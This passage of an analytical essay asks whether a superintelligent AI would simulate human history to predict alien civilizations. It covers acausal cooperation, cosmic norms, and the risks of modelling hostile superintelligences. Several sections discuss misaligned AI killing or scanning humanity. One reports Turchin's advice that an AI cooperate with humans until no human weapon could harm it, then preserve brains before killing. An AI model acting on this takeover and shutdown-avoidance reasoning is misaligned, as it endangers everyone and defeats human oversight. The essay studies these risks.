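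The agenda is named after changes to how two parties bargain that leave both at least as well off as before, whatever they would otherwise have demanded. For example, two civilizations might agree to simulate a war if their demands clash, and to abide by the result. Each would expect to end up with as much territory as if it had fought, and neither would suffer the destruction. But less harmful clashes encourage bolder demands. In the table above, if the damage from war fell from 1 to 0, an AI facing a 31 per cent chance of refusal would demand 0.8 instead of half. So both sides would also have to promise to demand no more than they would if the war were real.

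All these methods work best if the parties adopt them before they know who would gain from a clash. Civilizations that have not met would therefore have to predict which methods a stranger would recognize as fair. This is harder to do from theory if ideas of fairness vary as much among species as they do among human societies.

### Cooperating with civilizations that can never meet

In a very large universe, most civilizations are too far apart ever to exchange a signal. Some philosophers think they could still engage in acausal cooperation, in which parties that cannot communicate each act on a model of the other or on the similarity of their reasoning.

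*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduces the idea with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter asking them to answer C or D. Answering C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while answering D gives the player $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone answers C, but only $5 if everyone answers D. Yet a player always gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do.

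Oesterheld recommends C because people who think alike tend to choose alike, so your answer is evidence of theirs even though it doesn't cause it. If choosing C raises the probability you should assign to each of the others choosing C by r, it raises your expected payoff by 19 × $2 × r, or $38r. This exceeds the $5 you give up if r is above about 13 per cent. People who count only what their choice would cause reject this argument and answer D.

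Oesterheld then replaces the players with civilizations. Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. It could reduce suffering slightly further, or it could create art and happy lives, which agents elsewhere value far more. Choosing to help them is evidence that similar agents with other values will choose to reduce suffering where they live. An agent may benefit others that can't help it in return, because its choice is also evidence about agents that can.

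This gives an AI a reason to forecast civilizations it will never meet, since it cannot help them without some idea of what they value. Oesterheld describes two ways to learn about their values. One is to study the people on Earth who accept this kind of reasoning, or humans in general. The other is to study the processes that produce values, including biological evolution, cultural change and the creation of superintelligent AIs, and work out what values they would produce elsewhere. History runs would be a very ambitious version of the second method.

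He thinks the available evidence is weak. The sample of human cooperators is tiny, their values may be accidents of their history, and most cooperators elsewhere may be AIs. He expects that studying the processes could in principle be enough, but that predicting how they play out is probably very difficult in practice. He suggests starting from human values and asking which of them evolution and culture tend to favour.

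How accurate the estimates must be depends on how alien values are distributed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, argues that human values are fragile. A future with nearly everything people care about except their dislike of boredom might repeat one excellent experience forever. If the values of other species form small, isolated clusters, an AI that slightly misjudged one of them might produce something that nobody wants. If they fill a continuous region instead, a near miss would still benefit someone, and Oesterheld points out that it doesn't matter who. The AI could use a varied set of history runs to find out which is closer to the truth.

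Until then, it could still favour values that many civilizations probably share. Oesterheld is confident that few aliens care about the United States, but that many care about satisfying the preferences of at least some others.

A paperclip maximizer may find few opportunities for such trades. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. They cannot both gain from cooperating, because any steel one uses for the other's goal is no longer available for its own. Cooperation is worthwhile when one side can provide something the other values highly while giving up little of what it wants itself. For example, a paperclip maximizer could leave a few living planets alone for agents that care about them, in the hope that some of those agents make paperclips. Whether it would gain from this depends on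 how many such agents exist and how closely their choices correlate with its own.

### Putting numbers on weak evidence

The idea is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* estimates how much more ECL should make us care about evolved aliens. He gives a one-in-three chance that on reflection he would hold fairly simple values, such as maximizing pleasure, and supposes that a third of evolved civilizations would share them. Otherwise his values would be complex, and he would care about a benefit to another civilization a tenth as much as about a benefit to his own. On average, a benefit to a random evolved civilization is then worth about 18 per cent as much to him as the same benefit to his own civilization.

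Finnveden then guesses that his choices correlate a third as strongly with those of civilizations that don't share his values as with those of civilizations that do. Under ECL, he therefore also counts a third of the other 82 per cent of the value, which raises the 18 per cent to 0.18 + 0.82 × ⅓, or about 45 per cent, roughly two and a half times as much. He expects that with more thought he would settle on a multiple between 1.5 and 10, and he warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

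The correlation matters most for an agent whose values hardly overlap with anyone else's. With an overlap near zero, the same formula gives about 33 per cent, all of it from the correlation. But if only other paperclip maximizers reason like a paperclip maximizer, its correlation with everyone else is also near zero, and it has almost no reason to help them. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* argues that such cooperation is plausibly worthwhile, but also mentions reasons to think that an agent can use only a small fraction of the influence it has through correlation.

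Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* argues that misaligned AIs are less promising partners for humans than evolved aliens are, because their minds probably differ more from ours. The order may be reversed for the forecasting AI, since its choices might be stronger evidence about other AIs than about any evolved species. In that case, it would mainly need to predict the goals of other AIs, not the values of the species that built them.

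A detailed simulation can also remove the basis for cooperation. Finnveden notes that an agent which treats its choices as evidence can influence only what it has not yet learned, so learning more can reduce its influence. If the AI has already simulated a distant civilization and seen it refuse to help, the AI's own choice can no longer be evidence that the civilization will help. If the AI has seen the civilization help, it has no further reason of this kind to help in return. An AI that wanted to cooperate in this way would therefore try to learn what distant civilizations value without learning what they decide. This is another reason to prefer statistics about many civilizations to the simulated conversations that Tallinn imagined.

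### Bostrom's cosmic norms

If many civilizations model one another, they might settle on common rules. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that such rules may well exist and that any superintelligence humans build should follow them. Bostrom's "cosmic host" could include advanced civilizations, the operators of simulations or even gods. He thinks such a host probably exists because it could arise in several independent ways. For instance, the universe may be infinite, or humans may be living in a simulation.

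According to Bostrom, the members of the host might come to agree because advanced societies develop in similar ways, because they meet and negotiate, or because each predicts the others' choices and adjusts its own. They could also influence places they don't control. For example, a civilization could treat its own region in ways that a distant AI would like or dislike, depending on how it expects that AI to behave. An AI that understood this would have a prudential reason to comply. Bostrom thinks it could have moral reasons too, and compares the situation to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with people who have all asked to keep the window open. Even someone strong enough to close it may have reason to respect their wishes.

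Common norms would be very useful in a commitment race, because two AIs that knew the accepted way to divide a region would not go to war over whether to use Nash's rule or its rival. But Bostrom says little about what the norms contain, and he doesn't settle which of those rules the AIs should use. He lists several ways to share influence, including one vote per civilization and one vote per joule of energy, and warns humans not to insist on whichever seems fairest to them.

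In 2026, a critic on LessWrong listed the assumptions the argument depends on. Advanced civilizations must be rational in broadly similar ways, able to coordinate over vast distances, and interested in what happens far away. Some of their preferences must also give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. The critic doubts each assumption. Some civilizations might be indifferent to everyone else or spend billions of years dormant. Radically different minds might use different decision theories, which would make them hard to model and weaken any correlation between their choices. A rule that holds only because a strong civilization can impose it on a weak one would also be domination rather than a norm.

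The last premise matters most for the forecasting AI. It could learn from simulations what norms would emerge among the civilizations it had imagined, but not whether any of those civilizations exist. If it and its neighbours reasoned their way to different norms, each might treat the other as an offender. The AI should probably use its guess about cosmic norms to suggest an opening offer, and avoid committing to punish those who depart from those norms.

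### Letting an AI model its rivals

The simulated neighbour could be dangerous as well as the real one. In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Yudkowsky advises against letting an AI think about alien civilizations that might contain superintelligences, unless its designers are extremely confident in its values and robustness. To predict a hostile superintelligence closely, the AI might in effect have to run one, and that mind might find a way to influence the system running it. The AI might also change its behaviour because of threats it expects such a mind to make, or because it comes to believe that distant simulators control its surroundings. And it might create simulated people and harm them.

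Yudkowsky knows of no task that requires an AI of limited scope to think about distant superintelligences, so he suggests designing the first advanced AIs not to think about aliens at all. This would be awkward, because a capable AI would naturally consider aliens when it tried to explain why the sky looks empty.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that he found the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He argued that it would matter only if AI development on Earth were so slow that speculating about aliens was a much better route to powerful AI than other approaches. An AI with that much computing power would presumably also be thinking about how to think. Its designers would then need it to judge its own robustness accurately, a problem they more or less have to solve anyway. He added that people who raise concerns that sound crazy should meet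 a higher standard of proof, or researchers will stop listening to serious concerns.

Yudkowsky answered that he meant an AI whose designers had deliberately given it limited goals, so that it used only a fraction of its abilities. If such an AI modelled a smaller, hostile mind that had no such limits, the smaller mind might win. He agreed that this was not among the first dangers to explain to people who already struggled to take the subject seriously.

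Christiano's reply is strong as advice about what humans should work on now. It is weaker for an AI that simulates alien civilizations until they build superintelligences, because that AI would be deliberately creating many powerful and possibly hostile minds. A misaligned AI would have its own reasons to be careful, since a simulated rival that changed the AI's goals would defeat the purpose of the forecast.

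The AI could run each simulated superintelligence on isolated hardware, more slowly than itself, and let out only a few numbers, such as the share of a region that the rival demands. It could also replace the simulated rival with a model too simple to plan against it. Both precautions reduce what the AI can learn. A rival's demands depend on how it reasons about the AI, and a model too simple to be dangerous may not reproduce that reasoning well enough to show when the real rival would refuse an offer.

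## Judging whether the simulations are worth running

Even if the AI could make a forecast safely, the forecast might be a poor use of its computers. In 2012, Kaj Sotala was collecting material for a survey he later published with Roman Yampolskiy. In *Wanted*, he asked LessWrong readers for arguments that AIs would always need something that only humans have. One reply started a debate about whether studying human history to predict aliens would be a good use of an AI's computers.

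### The 2012 exchange

The commenter claimed that many kinds of superintelligence would preserve their history, run historical simulations and study their own origins intensely to help them understand what forms aliens might take. Humans would then probably survive as objects of study. The commenter thought this applied even to an AI whose only goal was gold atoms, but not to as many as 99 per cent of the superintelligences that people are likely to build.

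A second commenter agreed that an AI would have this motive but did not find it reassuring. An AI that studies people in order to predict hostile aliens has no reason to give them long or pleasant lives, whether they are simulations, brains in vats or inhabitants of a staged world like the one in the film *The Truman Show*. If it wants accurate history, their lives will probably be as short and hard as they were in the past. The commenter also expected the work to take only a tiny share of an interstellar civilization's resources, because each additional unit devoted to modelling aliens would yield fewer insights, especially ones the AI could act on.

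Another participant asked why the AI would need living people for long, since a single generation should provide more than enough data. A defender of the idea thought the study could go on for billions of years, because aliens might threaten the AI's existence and humans were a source of evidence about them that would be hard to exhaust. A sceptic replied that keeping or simulating humans would also have to be a better use of the next unit of resources than anything else the AI could think of.

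The sceptic listed alternatives: studying AIs and their history, studying other life on Earth, creating life forms designed for experiments, and raising or simulating a limited number of humans. The defender answered that nobody can replace human history once it is lost, and that an AI would be unlikely to throw away clues about its biggest long-term threat. But the defender conceded that human history would matter less after contact with advanced aliens, and was not very confident in the argument as a whole.

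Neither side denied that an AI would want to predict aliens. They disagreed about how many resources it would devote to this and whether it would need humans. The earlier bargaining example allows a rough calculation of both.

### What a better forecast would be worth

In that example, where a refusal leaves the AI with nothing, it should demand 0.8 of a disputed region if fewer than 37.5 per cent of neighbours insist on half, and otherwise demand half. If it learned that 31 per cent of neighbours (30.6 before rounding) insist on half, and not 38, it would demand 0.8 and get about 0.555 of the region on average, which is 0.055 more than it would get by demanding half.

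The AI would gain far more by knowing which neighbours insist on half. It could then demand half from those and 0.8 from everyone else, and would get about 0.71 on average. It can learn from simulated histories how common each type of neighbour is, but it has to observe a particular neighbour to learn which type that neighbour is.

Before it runs the simulations, the AI should expect to gain less than 0.055, because it doesn't know that they will lower its estimate. Suppose it thinks the share of species that align their AIs is equally likely to be 30 per cent, as in the example, or two thirds, as Soares guessed. If AIs that lost their makers' values occupy twice the volume of those that kept them, 31 per cent of neighbours insist on half in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. The average is about 40 per cent, so without more evidence the AI should demand half. If the simulations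 settled the question, the AI would have an even chance of gaining 0.055 of the region or nothing, so its expected gain is about 0.028.

The gain also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the AI could then keep a tenth of the region, or if a war would destroy a fifth of the region's value, the AI's best demand is the same whether the estimate is 31 or 38 per cent, so correcting the estimate would gain it nothing.

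Only part of the AI's territory will be in dispute. If that part is 1 per cent, gaining 0.028 of it is worth 28 galaxies to an AI with 100,000. Most of those galaxies are small, but together they would contain nearly 3 billion stars. By comparison, a million history runs that model the oceans in millimetre cubes would occupy 32 planet-sized computers for a thousand years. Grace was right that using few resources is not enough to justify a project, but few other projects would gain billions of stars by using 32 planet-sized computers. Even if only a millionth of the territory were in dispute, the expected gain would be about 280,000 stars.

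The most detailed simulations, however, would use cubes the size of a bacterium. Completing a million of them in a thousand years would require 32 trillion planet-sized computers, or about three for every star the AI will ever own. The AI would have far fewer computers before it launched its probes, but it could postpone most of the work because contact is probably a long way off.

### How quickly the returns fall

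The second commenter's point about falling returns also holds in the example. Suppose the true share is 30.6 per cent, and the AI estimates it from independent, unbiased runs that each end with an expanding AI. The table shows how likely the AI is to estimate above 37.5 per cent and so make the wrong demand. It also shows the average loss from such mistakes if the disputed region contains 100 billion stars.

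| Number of runs | Chance of the wrong demand | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 per cent | About 370 million stars |
| 1,000 | About one in a million | About 6,000 stars |
| 2,000 | Less than one in ten billion | Less than one star |

After about 2,000 runs, the AI would gain almost nothing from further runs that only refined this estimate. Even a disputed region with 300 times as many stars would justify only a few hundred more runs.

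The AI might also want separate estimates for a thousand kinds of neighbour, which would take about two million runs at the same precision. It would need many more runs to study rare but very aggressive civilizations, or if most runs ended without a civilization. The total would probably still be a tiny share of its resources, as the second commenter predicted. After those runs, the AI should put more resources into checking its models than into repeating the simulations.

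### Whether other evidence would do as well

The sceptic's alternatives are easier to compare once we know what the AI needs to find out. In the example, if a fraction *a* of species align their AIs, the share of neighbours that insist on half is

(0.8a + 0.2 × 2(1 − a)) ÷ (a + 2(1 − a)).

This exceeds 37.5 per cent when *a* is above about 0.45, so the AI's demand depends on whether more than about 45 per cent of species succeed at alignment.

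If only 30 per cent succeed, AIs that lost their makers' values hold 82 per cent of the occupied volume. An error of 10 percentage points about how those AIs bargain would change the forecast by about 8 points, while the same error about the evolved species would change it by less than 2. Even if every species insisted on equal splits, only 34 per cent of neighbours would do so, and the AI should still demand 0.8. In this case the sceptic was right that AIs are better evidence than humans. They are also convenient to study, because the AI could train thousands of small AIs by different methods and on different data, then see how they bargain.

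The species matter much more if two thirds of them succeed at alignment. AIs with their makers' values then hold half the volume, and the forecasting AI should demand half if more than 55 per cent of species insist on equal splits. But it can't tell from its own past which case it is in, because that past contains only one attempt at alignment. To estimate how often others succeed, it would have to run simulations that vary the species, their institutions and the way they build AI. I think this is the best argument for simulating histories, and it applies mainly to their last few decades.

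Studying animals can show how selection affects sharing, aggression and intelligence, and real animals provide a check on simulated ones. Animals can't show how values pass from makers to machines, because no other species on Earth has built an AI. The defender in 2012 was right that an AI that studied only non-human life would miss the most interesting part of its own origins, but it could study human records as well.

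A simulation can omit a process that its designer doesn't know about, but a real organism designed for an experiment obeys all the laws of chemistry without anyone having to program them. The exchange did not mention this advantage. The AI could create two animals that differ only in how many young they have, let them evolve on separate worlds, and compare how their descendants share food. A thousand generations of an animal that breeds once a year would take a thousand years, and an AI with hundreds of millions of years to prepare could wait that long. A billion years of evolution would probably take too long. The AI could use short experiments to correct its simulations, which can cover long periods much faster.

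### Whether the motive would keep people alive

If the AI does want to simulate human history, it needs information about humans. Turchin argues in *Message to Any Future AI* that this is a reason to spare them. An AI that killed everyone early on might find it harder to reconstruct the human past, and so harder to estimate how AIs like itself arise or which alien AIs it might meet. It might also discover other uses for humans later, and it can reverse a decision to spare them but not a decision to kill them.

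Turchin adds that an AI would need very few resources to spare people. At 10 tons of material per person, space habitats for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tons, less than a hundred-billionth of the easily available solid matter in the Solar System. He asks the AI to devote a millionth of its resources to treating humans well, which is about 100,000 times as much. But he estimates only about a 1 per cent chance that his message would make an unsafe AI safer.

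Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* explains why an AI might not save people even if doing so took few of its resources. Earth blocks about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, when it was $170 billion, would be about $77, and he does not send $77 to everyone who asks. An AI likewise needs a reason to give up even a trivial share of its resources. Turchin does offer a reason, so the comparison doesn't refute him, but that reason must favour living people over every substitute.

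Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would take much interest in humans. They address the question in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their view, a superintelligence could learn about the world without feeling curiosity, just as chess programs win without feeling determined. Even if it did value interesting minds, humans would almost certainly not be the most interesting ones it could make from the same matter and energy. An AI that wanted to preserve its history could keep a digital record or preserved brains, and perhaps occasionally run copies of people. They think most of these outcomes would not be happy.

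In the most plausible story they can think of where humanity lives on, the AI keeps records of the humans it killed, its probes meet aliens, and the aliens buy a copy of the records and simulate the people in them for their own purposes.

Yudkowsky and Soares have the better argument here, because forecasting requires data and nearly all the data could outlast the people. Turchin himself estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could store exabytes (billions of gigabytes). If a detailed brain scan takes a million gigabytes, scans of 8 billion people would fit into tens of kilograms of this material. The space habitats would need more than a trillion times that mass.

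The AI might not scan everyone either. Turchin points out that each person has a lot of unique information, but much of it would not improve a forecast of how aliens bargain. A million scans, chosen to represent every society, might be enough, which would leave out more than 99.98 per cent of humanity.

Humans might always have some value for research, but less than the AI could get by using the same resources in another way. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote an economic historian on a similar case, the working horses of Britain. There were 3.25 million of them in 1901 and fewer than 2 million in 1924, after engines had replaced them. Every horse could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

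Living people would be most useful to the AI early on, before it had good scanners, but they would also be most dangerous to it then, since they might still be able to switch it off. Turchin replies that attacking humans would provoke resistance, and that the AI would do better to cooperate with them until no human weapon could harm it. If it must kill people, he recommends that it freeze or scan their brains first so that it can bring them back. Frozen brains would probably be nearly as useful for the forecast as living ones, so the forecasting motive can explain why an AI would keep a record of humanity but not why it would let anyone go on living.

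### Sparing humans to impress the neighbours

An AI that expects to meet aliens has another possible reason to spare its makers, and this one would require living people. According to *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a forum post, other civilizations might one day learn how the AI treated the species that built it. If it had killed them, those civilizations might conclude that it was ruthless and attack it or refuse to trade with it. Keeping humans alive and well would be a precaution that takes few of the AI's resources.

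The strength of this reason depends on how the AI makes decisions. An AI that considers only what its choices cause would spare humans if someone might reward it for doing so. One that treats its choices as evidence might spare them or not, because it could take mercy as a sign that it will get on well with others, or ruthlessness as a sign that it will survive. According to the post, the motive is strongest in an AI that reasons as if choosing for every similar agent, since sparing its makers would then mean that other AIs also show restraint.

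The precaution works only if others can check it. A distant observer might be unable to tell thriving humans from ones forced to look happy, and faking the evidence might be easier than keeping people well. The post admits it has no strong answer to this. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that two AIs might inspect each other's minds directly, or jointly build a third AI that both trust, and so have little need to judge each other by how they treated their makers. The post replies that an AI would be reluctant to open its mind to a stranger that might be more advanced, because doing so would expose its weaknesses.

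The forecast would affect how much the precaution was worth. Suppose one neighbour in ten would concede an extra 1 per cent of the disputed region to an AI that had spared its makers. In the example, this would be worth an average of 100 million stars, far more than the AI would need to keep humans comfortable. But if another one in ten saw mercy as weakness and held out for 1 per cent more, the gain would vanish. The AI could learn which kind of neighbour was more common only by studying them, so it would have some reason to leave humans alive until it had finished. If it killed humans and kept scans of them, it could re-create them later, but its neighbours might not regard that as sparing them.

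### The people inside the simulations

Far more people might live inside the simulations than outside them. If each of 2,000 runs covered 150 years with an average population of 5 billion, the simulated people would live a total of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ years. That is about 300 times the total for all humans so far, assuming 100 billion people have lived 50 years each. Every run that reached the present would also have billions of people alive when the AI got its result, and the AI would then have no reason to continue the run.

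All this matters morally only if the simulated people are conscious or have some other claim to moral concern. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) gives rough probabilities for large social simulations, which he defines as those that model at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. He estimates about a 60 per cent chance that versions with conscious minds become feasible, if technological progress does not halt in the next century. If they do become feasible, he gives a 60 per cent chance that people deliberately run them on a large scale, a 40 per cent chance that people run them on a large scale without believing the minds are conscious, and a 25 per cent chance that nobody runs them on a large scale. (The first two could both happen.) Together, these figures imply a 45 per cent chance that large numbers of such simulations will exist.

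Saad's 25 per cent includes about 15 points for futures in which humans lose control to AIs that choose not to run such simulations. His figures cover simulations for any purpose, so we can infer little from them about how often an AI would run simulations to predict aliens. He also expects simulations without conscious minds to be more common than those with them. The same could well be true of a forecasting AI's simulations, because much of its work could use equations or simple rule-following agents. The detailed simulations it needed to check those models would be the most likely to contain someone who could suffer.

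Accurate histories would contain a great deal of suffering. For most of human history, close to half of all children died before adulthood, and a simulation that left out those deaths would get family size, inheritance and much else wrong. Simulations that start before humans would be worse. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, warns that a superintelligence might simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets to learn what kinds of extraterrestrials exist. Most wild animals die painfully and soon after birth, so most of the simulated ones would too. He thinks a paperclip maximizer would also do this research, since any generally intelligent AI would need science to achieve its goals.

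Tomasik also expects AIs preparing for conflict to simulate large numbers of possible battles in enough detail to be accurate. If the simulated soldiers were conscious, planning for a war that never happened could cause more suffering than an actual war. Settling a dispute by simulating a war would be humane only if the simulation included no one who could suffer.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) notes that digital minds might have grounds for moral or political status other than the capacity to suffer, and that it would not always be right to apply human norms to them unchanged. For example, stopping a simulation and storing its final state is not quite the same as killing the people in it, because the AI could restart it, though the difference would matter little to them if it never did.

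An AI that cared about its subjects could run far fewer detailed histories. In the example, stopping after 100 runs instead of 2,000 would avoid simulating 95 per cent of the people and lose the AI, on average, less than half a per cent of the disputed region. An aligned AI might well accept that loss, but one indifferent to its subjects would have no reason to. Saad suggests that simulated tests might sometimes be more ethical than real ones because the participants could agree to take part, but subjects who knew they were in a forecast might behave differently from the aliens they represent. Removing all their pain would also change how they bargain and fight.
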